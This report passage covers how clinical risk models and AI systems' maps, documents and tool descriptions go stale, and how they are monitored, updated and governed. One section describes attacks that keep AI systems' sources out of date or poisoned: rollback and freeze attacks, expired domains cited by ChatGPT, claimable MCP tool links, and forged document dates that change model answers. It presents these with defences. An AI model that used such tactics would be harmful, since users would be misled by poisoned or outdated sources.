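3. Otherwise, compare it with a version that changes both the intercept and the slope. Re-estimate all the weights only if doing so still fits significantly better.

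The procedure was tested on a model that predicts which prostate cancers are harmless enough to leave alone. Among the patients used to build the model, 20% had such a cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men in a Dutch screening programme. The model's predictions for the Dutch men were far too low. Re-estimating all the model's weights gave a much better fit than the original, so a single test against the original would have favoured full re-estimation. But it did not fit significantly better than shifting the intercept by 2.58 (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the shift. The re-estimated weights were overfitted, with an expected calibration slope of 0.86 in new patients.

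The tests can also miss an important change when there is little data. For a model of serious infection in feverish children, the procedure selected full re-estimation when it had all 2,019 patients. In small samples from the same data, it kept the original model 65% of the time.

Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues combine their drift detector, described in the previous section, with a similar test that favours small updates. Over ten years of surgery on veterans, their system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. For a kidney-injury model, monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations in six years. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that these updates gave better calibration than retraining every year.

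### How much recent data does each repair need?

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how the choice of repair depends on the amount of new data. They built a score from 14 questions in a 2015 survey of American high-school students and applied it to four later surveys. The score identifies students who report a suicide attempt in the past year, so it doesn't predict future attempts. Its ranking of students stayed stable, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

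The researchers then updated the score with 250 to 4,000 records from each later survey and tested it on other students from the same survey. They repeated this 50 times with different samples. The table shows how often each repair met their standard for close calibration when it used 1,000 records.

| Survey | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
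| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 250 records, re-estimating all the weights lowered the c-statistic by about 0.04, and shifting the intercept gave more accurate predictions in every repetition. A typical sample of 250 contained only 19 to 27 students who had reported an attempt, too few to estimate so many weights reliably. With 2,000 records, the intercept shift met the standard at least 92% of the time.

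Shifting the intercept, the simplest repair, suited these surveys because the calibration slope stayed close to 1 throughout. It would have worked less well if the importance of individual questions had changed. Replacing the 2015 score with a newer one, built from the survey just before the target year, was not reliably better and met the standard in only one of three cases.

### A COVID-19 model that updated itself

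Death rates among hospital patients with COVID-19 changed quickly as treatments, vaccines and virus variants changed. The developers of *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* built a model from 7,346 patients admitted to 11 New York hospitals in March and April 2020. It estimated a patient's chance of surviving 28 days from six measurements, such as age and blood-test results. The developers then replayed the records of 25,677 later patients, up to April 2022, to test whether software could keep the model accurate. It worked as follows:

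1. The software takes 2,000 consecutive patients whose 28-day outcomes are known.
2. It calculates the average gap between the predicted risks and a smoothed curve of the observed rates.
3. If the gap exceeds 0.03, or three percentage points, it fits new values of a and b to those patients and uses them for later predictions.
4. It moves the window forward by 500 patients and repeats the check.

The average gap over the two years was 0.119 without updates and 0.016 with them. Shifting only the intercept reduced it to 0.021, and re-estimating all the weights reduced it to 0.014. The main problem was therefore a change in the overall death rate, which had fallen from 23% in the early patients to 11% in the later ones. The c-statistic was about 0.76 with or without updates. Two other kinds of model, including one made of decision trees, improved by similar amounts.

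Acting on the outdated model would have done more harm than good at many possible treatment cut-offs, while the updated versions generally gave a net benefit.

The software waited 28 days for each outcome, as it would have to in a working hospital. But it drew on a large group of hospitals, and a small hospital would take much longer to fill the window.

### QRISK's regular updates

QRISK estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British doctors use it to decide on preventive treatment. Jenkins and colleagues (2021) gave it as an example of a model updated every year with recent data. A later version, QRISK3, also includes predictors that QRISK2 lacked.

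Cardiovascular disease has become less common in British primary care, so a fixed model gradually comes to overestimate risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a British model overestimated risk more for patients who entered the data later, although the error was not large.

Yearly updates are difficult for a model that predicts ten-year outcomes, because nobody yet knows the full outcomes for recent patients. Jenkins and colleagues describe a method that estimates the model's weights from all available years but sets the baseline risk from a recent period only. They also note that yearly updates require more resources than occasional ones and still allow drift between updates.

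### The case against frequent updating

Jenkins and colleagues would go further than QRISK by having models adapt continually as data arrives. One objection is that frequent updates follow random variation. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients a month and adjusts its model's intercept monthly. If the true death rate is 2%, about 13% of months would have no deaths, and the formula would then set every patient's risk to zero. Ma and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in the 2021 survey, where the old score was already well calibrated and small updates mostly added error.

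Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) give a partial answer in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. Every three months from 2010 to 2015, they updated a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant, using only the latest quarter's patients. The table includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. Lower scores are better.

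| Quarterly update | Brier score | c-statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Chosen by Vergouwe's tests | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| All weights | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Quarterly re-estimation did badly because it calculated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. It improved when each update used two years of data. The tests selected re-estimation in 5 of the 24 quarters, so they did not fully prevent overfitting. But recalibration worked slightly better every quarter than every two years. This suggests that frequent updates are reasonable if they change only one or two numbers.

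Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with each quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a real hospital would have had to wait a year for the outcomes. The developers of the COVID-19 model found that ignoring such delays makes updating look better than it is. In *Implementation of a dynamic model*, Tanner (2024) also found a benefit, using a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis. Over ten years, considering an update whenever new data arrived and waiting for signs of decline both gave better results than never updating.

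A more serious objection is that an updated model may learn from outcomes that its earlier predictions changed, as with the 100 patients whom nurses watched more closely. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues using 130,000 critical-care admissions. After retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identifies.

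Updating less often only postpones this problem, because a yearly update can use the same distorted outcomes. Mishra and colleagues assume that the outcomes used for recalibration come from patients who did not receive the treatment, but a hospital that follows the model's advice will have few untreated high-risk patients. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues argue that developers must pay special attention to the treatments that patients in their data had already received. That requires good records of which patients received which treatments and when.

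Frequent changes can also confuse doctors. Shifting the intercept by −0.71 lowers a predicted risk of 3% to 1.5%. With a 2% cut-off like the one in T-MACS, two patients with identical test results could get different advice if one was seen before an update and the other after it. Jenkins and colleagues also accept that continual updating may not suit comparisons between hospitals, which need a common standard.

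But leaving a model alone can confuse doctors too. The developers of the COVID-19 model argue that average errors of nine or ten percentage points can delay decisions and reduce doctors' trust in the model. They recommend telling clinicians about updates. Small repairs are less disruptive. Shifting the intercept keeps patients in the same order, whereas Ma and colleagues found that re-estimating the weights changed which students scored highest. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) tests a compromise that selects updates partly for how well they preserve the original model's ranking.

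Recalibration can hide a fault that needs fixing. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a model without asking why its predictions are wrong. It cites the Framingham model of heart disease, which overestimated risk for Japanese American and Hispanic men and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. In both cases, researchers corrected the averages without discussing the causes. In the hospital systems that Kopanitsa studied, where missing and late inputs accompanied the loss of calibration, an automatic update might fit the model to the faulty data feed. Repairing the feed would then make the model's predictions wrong again.

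## Which checks can find outdated maps, documents and tool descriptions?

A hospital can tell that a risk model is out of date because it learns what happened to its patients, has many similar patients to compare, and can detect the model's errors by averaging. EuroSCORE's predictions were too high for whole groups of patients, so comparing total deaths with predicted deaths revealed the error. Maps, documents and tool descriptions only partly meet these conditions.

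### How far clinical monitoring carries over

A car soon gets evidence of whether its map is right, because its camera shows the road when it reaches the lane. Some tool changes cause errors, but silent ones don't, such as the refund tool's switch from dollars to cents. Documents give the least feedback. A lawyer who relies on an overruled decision may learn of the mistake months later from a judge, and the company that runs the chatbot may never find out.

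Checking one stored fact also reveals little about the others. Finding that one lane on a map is still open is almost no evidence about a lane across town. A clinical model, by contrast, applies the same few weights to every patient, so 1,000 patients test the same numbers. A heavily used tool is closer to the clinical model, because 1,000 refunds all test the same description.

The biggest difference is in what an average can show. Suppose a system answers questions from 10,000 entries, uses each equally often, and gets 5% of its answers wrong for unrelated reasons. One entry then goes stale, and every answer that relies on it is wrong. The overall error rate rises by 0.95 / 10,000, from 5% to 5.0095%. Over n graded answers, the standard deviation of the error rate is

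√(0.05 × 0.95 / n)

The rise reaches three standard deviations, the usual limit on a control chart, only when n is about 47 million. By then the system has used the stale entry about 4,700 times. In the earlier hospital example, 1,000 patients were enough.

Averages are better at revealing outdated entries when one event makes many stale at once, as when a court overturns a doctrine that hundreds of documents rely on. But someone has to check individual entries to find a single changed road or repealed rule.

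### Replacing an entry or trusting it less

Recalibration suits a model that is wrong by a similar amount for everyone. A general adjustment can't fix a map that shows one closed lane as open among thousands of correct entries, so the usual repair is to replace the outdated entry. For agent skills, Jiang and colleagues describe a final stage in which the operator watches for drift and then revises, replaces or retires the skill.

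Adding a correction beside the old material is a poor substitute for replacing it. In one of Shepard's tests, a search step ranked the correct update first regardless of how many updates there were. On questions that combined two facts, the small Llama model still scored at least 64 points lower than with the full text in its prompt, though its limited reasoning ability may explain part of the gap.

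When no replacement is ready, an operator can lower the system's trust in the entry. In the lane example at the start, allowing a 10% chance of staleness was enough to make the car stop. But doing this for the whole map causes unnecessary braking. Suppose the sensor gives its warning at 80% of closed lanes and 4% of open ones, so a warning is 20 times more likely at a closed lane. If the car allows for staleness in every entry, it will also brake at 4% of open lanes. It is better to lower trust only where there is a reason for doubt, such as a street where several cars have reported a mismatch, and only until a surveyor has been there. The re-ranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested does something similar for documents, with modest results.

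### Checking against the world or the original

Only live observation can find a change that nobody has recorded, such as the bridge that washed out overnight. Passing vehicles make these observations for a map, so a busy junction may be checked every few minutes and a back road once a month. The main drawback is false alarms, which greatly outnumber real changes with the detectors described earlier.

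An operator can test a tool with a harmless call, such as refunding $20 to a test account and checking how much arrives. This would reveal the change of unit. The operator can observe much less when checking a document, because a court's decision to overrule another exists only in records.

The next option is to compare the stored copy with the upstream source it came from. The delay is then the time between checks plus the time the publisher takes to make the change. Web servers are supposed to avoid unnecessary downloads by answering a conditional request, which asks for a page only if it has changed. Mansoor and colleagues tried this with 53 servers that supplied the necessary version information. Only 11.3% of the servers handled the request as intended, and the rest sent the whole page again. The average request took 565 milliseconds, about half as long as an ordinary download.

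Comparing files also flags many changes that don't matter. When Mansoor and colleagues graded answers to 250 questions, only 17.2% of the page changes they had detected made an answer wrong.

The more serious weakness is that the important change may be in another document. Comparing a stored copy of *Chevron* with the Supreme Court's own copy would show no problem, even though the Court has since overruled the decision. The operator has to consult a record of status, such as a list of overruled decisions, withdrawn guidelines or deprecated functions. The upstream source can also be out of date, as the Pentagon's target database was.

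### Asking questions with known answers

An operator can also test the whole system by regularly asking it questions that someone knows the current answers to. A daily question about the service's port would test the memory store, the search and the language model together.

Asking a system about recent additions can catch faults that comparing documents misses. *LENS* (2026) tested systems that kept using old search indexes after a collection of documents had grown. These systems lost most of their ability to answer questions about the new documents. Two systems that searched the documents directly performed about the same as before. The documents could all have been current, so only a question about a recent addition would have revealed the old index.

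Standard retrieval tests don't detect outdated information. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that the well-known RGB benchmark and its successors never change their documents. A system can therefore score well on them and still fail to handle an update.

Somebody has to keep a test's expected answers current, or the test will mark correct answers wrong. Chen, Canini and colleagues avoided some of this work by asking AI search services about public counters that only go up. For tools, a company can use test inputs written from release notes. With any of these methods, 50 questions can directly test only about 50 facts, so in a collection of 10,000 entries, about 9,950 would not be directly tested.

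### What an audit of 300 entries can show

In a sampled audit, staff pick entries at random and check each one against the best evidence they can find. Suppose they check 300 of 10,000 entries and find none stale. If a share p of all the entries were stale, the probability of such a clean result would be about

(1 − p)^300

This falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the staff can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the collection is stale. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.

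One per cent of 10,000 is still 100 entries. If exactly one entry in the collection is dangerously out of date, the probability that the sample included it is 300 / 10,000, or 3%. The audit is therefore good evidence about the collection as a whole but almost none about that entry. To have a 95% chance of including it, the staff would have to check 9,500 entries.

Repeating the audit helps, but slowly. Auditing a new random sample of 300 entries every month gives about a 31% chance (1 − 0.97^12) of including the dangerous entry within a year. Working through the collection in order, without repeats, raises this to 36%, but a full pass takes nearly three years. At ten minutes per entry, each month's audit takes 50 hours.

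Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every stale entry they check. The staff who reviewed the Minab entry apparently did not recognise that it was stale. If reviewers notice only half of the stale entries, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the stale share is below about 2%.

A better plan is to check every entry that could do serious harm. If there are 400, this takes only a little more work than checking the random sample, which the staff can then use to estimate the condition of the rest. However, they have to know in advance which entries are dangerous, and the school's entry presumably looked like the entry for any other military building.

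### Dates, disagreements and counts

An expiry date limits how long an entry can go without a check, but it doesn't detect changes. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes rules that discard memories after a set number of days as predictable and easy to debug, but "blind to context". If facts last two years on average and every entry expires after one, 39% of entries are stale by the time they expire. The other 61% are still correct, but someone has to recheck them anyway. Deleting expired entries without a recheck would take less work, and Du notes that a stale memory can be worse than none. But deletion would be reckless in some settings, and Du gives the example of a medical agent for which a missing allergy record could be life-threatening.

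Comparing two sources is often the quickest way to notice that one of them has changed, because they disagree as soon as either is updated. The comparison has to match facts rather than wording, as Yadav's replacement rule does. That matching can easily fail, as Murshed's tests with shortened names showed.

Even when a check correctly detects that two sources disagree, it doesn't show which one is right. Two sources can also agree because both were copied from the same outdated record. A check can compare only the sources it can access, and at Minab those did not include the analyst's note.

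Counting errors and uses is the easiest check, since most systems already keep logs. If a popular tool renames a parameter, failed calls rise within minutes. A drop in use can also be a sign of a problem, as with the hospital alerts that stopped firing. But a change that doesn't make calls fail won't raise the error count, and a tool that an agent calls twice a month is used too rarely to show a pattern.

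| Check | What it finds | Delay | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live observation | Visible changes, even unrecorded ones | Until the next visit or test call | Sensors, false alarms | Changes in law or policy, rarely visited places |
| Upstream source | Changes to the original file | Time between checks, plus the publisher's own delay | Repeated downloads, irrelevant changes | A replacement published elsewhere, a stale original |
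| Known answers | Faults anywhere in the system, including old indexes | Until the next test | Keeping the answers current | Facts that no question covers |
| Sampled audit | The approximate stale share | Until the next audit | Staff time | Most individual stale entries |
| Expiry date | Entries that need a recheck | Up to the full lifetime | Rechecking facts that still hold | Changes before the date |
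| Disagreement | Conflicts between old and new records | Until one source changes | Matching facts across sources | Shared errors, unconnected sources |
| Error and use counts | Failed calls, sudden changes in use | Minutes to years, depending on traffic | Little, if logs exist | Silent changes, rarely used entries |

### Estimating the risk before reusing an answer

FreshCache (Mansoor et al., July 2026) is a more flexible kind of expiry date. Answering a question from the web requires a search, several downloads and a language model, so companies save money by reusing earlier answers to similar questions. Before reusing an answer, FreshCache estimates the chance that the stored material is out of date.

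It sorts questions into five classes by how quickly the relevant web pages change, from "timeless" to "real time". Each class has a half-life h, the time after which half of its pages have changed. For material of age t, the estimated risk is

risk = 1 − 2^(−mt/h)

The multiplier m makes the estimate stricter for finished answers (1.5) than for lists of relevant pages (1.2) or the text of the pages (1.0). FreshCache reuses an item if its risk is at most 10% for an answer, 20% for a list, or 35% for a page's text. The old and new questions must also be similar and name the same things, so that FreshCache doesn't answer a question about the iPhone 16 Pro with the price of an iPhone 16.

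For the "medium" class, which includes financial and news facts, the half-life is 15 hours. By the formula, the system can reuse an answer for about an hour and a half, a list of pages for four hours and the text for nine. It never reuses answers about live traffic or weather.

A second version replaces the formula with a small neural network whose inputs also include how often the particular website changes and what type of answer the question needs. Mansoor and colleagues tested both versions on 31,201 questions, including paraphrases, against web pages they downloaded again after 24 hours. They counted an item as stale if any of its source pages had changed.

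| Method | Stale share of reused items | Searches saved |
|---|---|---|
| FreshCache, neural network | 0.1% | 97% |
| FreshCache, formula | 3.3% | 98% |
| SCALM, which favours popular stored answers | 5.2% | 96% |
| vCache, which learns how similar questions must be | 7.2% | 47% |
| Fixed lifetime for each class | 14.9% | 72% |

FreshCache's neural network approved a finished answer for only 4,131 of the questions, so the savings don't mean that it reused 97% of its answers. Most of the savings must have come from reusing lists of pages and reading the pages afresh. Some results for the formula version don't fit its description. In the 24-hour test, it reused page lists for 7,582 medium-class questions, although the formula gives a day-old list a risk of 74%.

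The results were much worse on data unlike FreshCache's own. On EvolvingQA, a set of questions about facts that change on Wikipedia, the neural network allowed reuse for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of those reused answers were wrong because they were stale. Overall accuracy was still 95.5% because most questions did not use a stored answer, so an operator watching only that figure would have missed the high error rate among reused answers.

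On a set of daily questions about sport, finance and current events, the neural network rejected almost all reuse of answers. The formula allowed reuse for 25.1% of questions and was wrong on 16.3% of those. Mansoor and colleagues recommend the formula for unfamiliar data because its performance declines more gradually, but an operator would still need to audit the reused answers separately.

### Keeping a system out of date on purpose

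The checks above assume that sources go stale through neglect. An attacker can also keep a system out of date without forging anything, because an old file still carries a valid signature. Software engineers have studied this problem closely because old versions of a program may contain security holes that newer versions have fixed.

The *Security* page of The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for protecting software updates, describes three relevant attacks. In a *rollback attack*, the attacker supplies files older than the ones a computer has already seen. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps supplying the same files, so the computer never learns that newer ones exist. In a *mix-and-match attack*, the attacker combines files that never existed together, so a car's map might show this year's lanes with last year's speed limits.

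A source's web address can also change hands. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, the domain lapses, and anyone can then register it and receive its remaining visitors. Infoblox, a network-security company, counted about 65,000 such re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026. One of the lapsed domains had belonged to a marketing service that another company bought. Major media sites kept linking to it, although the links returned nothing for years. Counting failed requests could have exposed the dead links long before February 2026, when an attacker registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

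Most re-registered domains are harmless or unused. In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) found 1.5 million re-registrations in 32 days of 2025. Infoblox's business customers contacted about 66,000 of these domains, and the researchers' software classified more than 9,000 as malicious, most commonly gambling sites. The researchers note that no standard exists for alerting users when a domain changes owner.

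AI systems can use material published by an expired domain's new owner. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes how ChatGPT cited a defunct arts charity's domain that now promotes gambling. The example comes from one consultant's testing, which Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* says was not a comprehensive study.

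Tools have the same weakness. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 1,379 dead links in public directories of tools for AI agents, including 212 to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined Maven Central, a public library of Java software unrelated to the Pentagon's Maven. It found 214 publishers whose accounts were still being used to release software after their domains had lapsed and been registered by someone else. This doesn't show that any of the accounts had been hijacked, since a publisher can keep an account after losing the domain.

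If an attacker takes over a source, the upstream check finds that the page has changed, and the software replaces a good copy with the attacker's. Operators therefore need to check who controls the source as well as what it contains. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes one such check. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, checks daily whether the domains behind its users' email addresses are lapsing. Owners usually have weeks to recover a lapsed domain, so PyPI can stop trusting an address before a stranger can buy the domain. It did this for more than 1,800 addresses in the first months. The check does not detect a domain that changes hands without expiring.

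*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes blocking material from any web domain registered after a chosen date. The rule would also block legitimate new sites.

Forging a date is even simpler, and it would defeat the re-ranker described earlier. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) found that changing a document's stated collection date can change a model's answer. Operators can test their own systems for this using the method in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), which gives the least relevant of 100 search results a date in 2025 and makes each more relevant result a year older, so that the most relevant one is dated 1926. If a language model then nearly reverses the order, dates are overriding relevance. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses a more realistic test,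 which republishes old claims with new dates and invented web addresses.

### Signed statements that expire

TUF's defence against freezing and rollback rests on the principle that "trust should expire if it is not renewed". The publisher's computer regularly signs a small timestamp file, which identifies the current list of files and expires soon afterwards. In outline, a client computer that wants an update goes through these steps, set out in the specification of The Update Framework:

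1. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature.
2. It rejects the file if its version number is lower than one the client has already accepted. This stops a rollback.
3. It rejects the file if it has expired. This exposes a freeze.
4. It checks that the list of files matches the one in the timestamp, which prevents mixing, and then downloads what it needs.

The publisher of a map or a collection of rulings could likewise sign a statement each day that, for example, version 412 is current until tomorrow. A car or chatbot without a valid statement would treat its copy as possibly out of date, even if every file in it was authentic. Forging the date on a document would not help an attacker who couldn't also produce the publisher's signature.

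An attacker who controls the connection can still block updates, and the client won't notice until the last statement it received expires. A statement that lasts a week therefore allows up to a week of undetected blocking. Shorter lifetimes shorten this period but make it more likely that a fault at the publisher will cause clients to reject good files.

The signing key is also exposed, because a computer that signs automatically has to keep the key online. The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that someone who steals this key can briefly freeze clients, and recommends replacing it often. The other important keys can stay offline, which limits what the thief can do.

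Some engineers doubt that regular re-signing is worth the effort. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign software, calls it by far the most controversial part of TUF and says it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Clients can also fail to enforce TUF's rules. One client library documented on Docs.rs has an "Unsafe" setting that accepts expired files, and Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in another version of TUF that let attackers force older software on clients.

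Signed timestamps protect a file on its way from the publisher to the user. They prove that the publisher still offers the file as current, but a computer can renew the signature every day without anyone checking whether the contents are true. The outdated entry for the Minab school would have passed all of these checks for ten years.

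## Who is responsible for keeping background knowledge current?

Most AI systems get their background knowledge through several organisations, and each can assume that another is checking whether the sources are still accurate.

A hospital's AI assistant, for example, might answer doctors' questions by searching clinical guidelines. A medical society publishes each guideline and decides when to replace it. A supplier collects guidelines from many societies and sells them together. A developer splits them into passages, builds the search index and connects it to a language model. The hospital operates the assistant, and its doctors rely on the answers.

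Delays add up along this chain. Suppose the supplier collects new guidelines every month, the developer rebuilds the index every three months, and the hospital installs a new version every six months. If the schedules are unrelated, a new guideline takes five months on average to reach a doctor and can take ten. Everyone has kept to their own schedule, so nobody is at fault unless someone is responsible for the total delay.

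Other failures happen when one organisation passes material to the next. A society may withdraw a guideline without replacing it, and a supplier that looks only for new files will keep selling the old one. The developer's software may drop the withdrawal notice when it splits the document into passages. The hospital may pay for updates but never install them.

### How aviation divides the work

Aircraft carry a database of airports, runways, radio frequencies and routes. *Airborne Navigation Databases*, a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for pilots, describes who maintains it. The FAA notifies a database provider of each change, and the provider codes it into the database, which is reissued every 28 days. The maker of the cockpit equipment chooses which records to include and may leave some out to save storage. The aircraft's operator is ultimately responsible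 for the quality of the data, and the pilots are responsible for checking that it is current.

A change usually has to reach the provider 21 days before a database edition takes effect. A change that just misses this cut-off waits almost seven weeks instead of three. Charts typically have a cut-off of only 10 days, so a chart and a database that take effect on the same day can contain conflicting information.

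European rules also give duties to the organisations at the start of the chain. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 139/2014* (2014) requires airports to monitor the data that others publish about them and to notify the publishers of necessary changes. *Annex I to Decision 2017/003/R* (2017), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), recommends that database providers hold a certificate. According to Aerossurance's *EASA Decisions on Management of Aeronautical Databases / Part-DAT*, this change meant that aircraft operators no longer had to audit their suppliers.

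Those who use the data also have to report errors to those who supply it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *NCC.IDE.H.260 Management of aeronautical databases* requires an operator that finds a dangerous error to report it to the database provider, tell its crews and make sure that nobody uses the affected data.

Even this system can fail if the original record is wrong. The FAA handbook describes Airpark South, a Missouri airport that had been closed for nearly two years but still appeared on charts as open. Its official status was "indefinitely" closed, and only a permanent closure would have removed it from the charts. Everyone further down the chain could copy that entry correctly and on time and still pass on the error.

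### Flying with an expired database

Airlines need formal permission to fly with certain equipment out of order. In 2017 the FAA decided that they don't need this permission for an expired navigation database, because the database "continues to operate normally", according to the FAA's *Updated Information on Navigation Database Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL) Relief*. Stale data fails silently for the same reason.

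The FAA doesn't ground the aircraft, but it tells operators to check the data for the planned route before the flight, for instance by comparing it with current charts. If the charts for that route have changed, the crew should not use the database.

Comparing every course and altitude takes time, so FAA charts show the date the FAA last amended each landing or departure procedure. If that date is on or after the day the database expired, the crew must not use the database for that procedure. The FAA's *Procedure Amendment Effective Date* (2023) records a dispute over this rule. A representative of the chart publisher Jeppesen pointed out that the date also changes when the FAA amends something the database doesn't contain, such as a note on the chart. Crews may then reject data that is still correct.

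FAA staff replied that they had never based the date on database changes alone, and that doing so would be a huge undertaking. The matter was still open after the second meeting of 2024. After decades of refining these rules, aviation still lacks an agreed way to show that a change matters to the person relying on the data.

### Speed-limit maps in cars

Since July 2024, all new cars in the EU have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit and warns drivers who exceed it. These systems typically combine a camera with a map. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), as amended in 2023, requires them to show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive. The manufacturer must maintain that reliability for 14 years after making the vehicle.

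If the system uses a map, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year. The updates are free for seven years, after which the manufacturer can charge a reasonable fee. The car's map version must also be easy to check.

However, the regulation doesn't require owners to install the updates, and it sets no date after which a car must stop using an old map. An owner who refuses to pay for updates in the eighth year may have a car that falls below the 90% standard, even though the manufacturer is responsible for meeting it until the fourteenth. The regulation reduces the danger in other ways. The European Commission states in the regulation's preamble that a numerical speed-limit sign on the road should always take precedence over other information in the car, and that the driver remains responsible for obeying the law.

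At the start of the chain, another EU regulation requires road authorities to make their speed-limit data available through national access points, and companies that provide traffic information must use that data once it reaches a minimum quality, according to *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025).

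### Rules for AI products

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before they go on sale, and a later change can require another review. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, the plan also covers how often updates may happen, whether they are automatic, and whether every site gets the same version.

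This kind of plan makes updating easier, but it doesn't set an expiry date for an unchanged model or source. If a guideline collection is part of the product, the manufacturer could presumably include new editions among its planned changes. If the manufacturer leaves them out, the plan does nothing to keep the collection current.

The hospital assistant may not need FDA review, because US law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that one condition is that clinicians can review the basis for the advice themselves. The CITI Program, a compliance training provider, says such software may use clinical guidelines. An assistant that shows doctors the relevant passage could therefore qualify. But if the passage comes from a withdrawn guideline, checking the answer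 against it won't tell the doctor whether the advice still holds.

A document can go out of date within weeks. The FDA issued a version of its own guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A supplier that collected documents once a month could have kept selling the first version for weeks after its replacement.

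In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it and pass relevant information to the provider. This monitoring should catch wrong answers caused by outdated guidelines if somebody recognises them as wrong. But Article 72 sets no review interval for documents that a system searches, and Article 10's data-quality rules concern the data used to train, validate and test a model.

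The 2024 text of the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A provider needs the latest amended text to find its deadline, and a legal chatbot that has only the 2024 text could give the wrong date.

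| Regime | Main duty | How often | At expiry | Outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation databases | Operator installs current data | Every 28 days | Check the route, and don't use changed data | Covered directly |
| EU speed assistance | Manufacturer offers map updates | At least yearly | No expiry date | Maps covered |
| FDA change plans | Manufacturer follows the authorised plan | Set in the plan | No expiry date | Only if the plan includes them |
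| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider monitors performance | Throughout the system's life | No expiry date | Only through their effect on performance |

Only aviation has a rule for what to do when data expires. Aviation authorities can also schedule many changes to take effect on the first day of an edition. Hospitals lack this advantage because medical societies publish new guidelines whenever they finish them.

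### A policy for the hospital assistant

The hospital therefore needs its own policy, starting with an inventory. For each guideline, staff record the publisher, the version, the date of the last check, and where the publisher announces replacements and withdrawals. They also list every copy, including those in the search index and any stored answers, because deleting a file from the library may leave its text in the index.

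Each guideline then needs a named owner with the authority to withdraw it. The chief pharmacist, for example, might own the guidelines on drug doses. The owner should be a person rather than a department, because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague has checked the guideline. When an owner leaves, the hospital has to reassign the guideline. One more person should be responsible for the total delay between a society's announcement and the assistant's answers reflecting it.

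How often should the owner check? More often if the guideline changes quickly or if outdated advice would do serious harm. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the average number of times a guideline changes per year, and h the cost of relying on an outdated version for a year. With a check every T years, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, so the yearly cost is roughly

c/T + hλT/2

This is lowest when

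T = √(2c / (λh))

If a check costs $20, the best intervals are:

| Cost of a year's reliance on old advice | Changes every five years | Changes every year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| $100,000 | 16 days | 1 week |

Any figure for harm is a guess, but the square root reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If the hospital underestimates the harm by a factor of four, the interval is only twice as long as it should be.

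The policy also has to state what happens when a check is overdue. A replaced or withdrawn guideline should go at once, but an overdue one may still be correct. The response can depend on the possible harm:

| Subject | Response when the check is overdue |
|---|---|
| Drug doses | Stop: give no answer and link to the publisher's page |
| Choice of treatment | Restrict: answer only if the publisher still lists the guideline as current |
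| General background | Warn: answer, and show the date of the last check |

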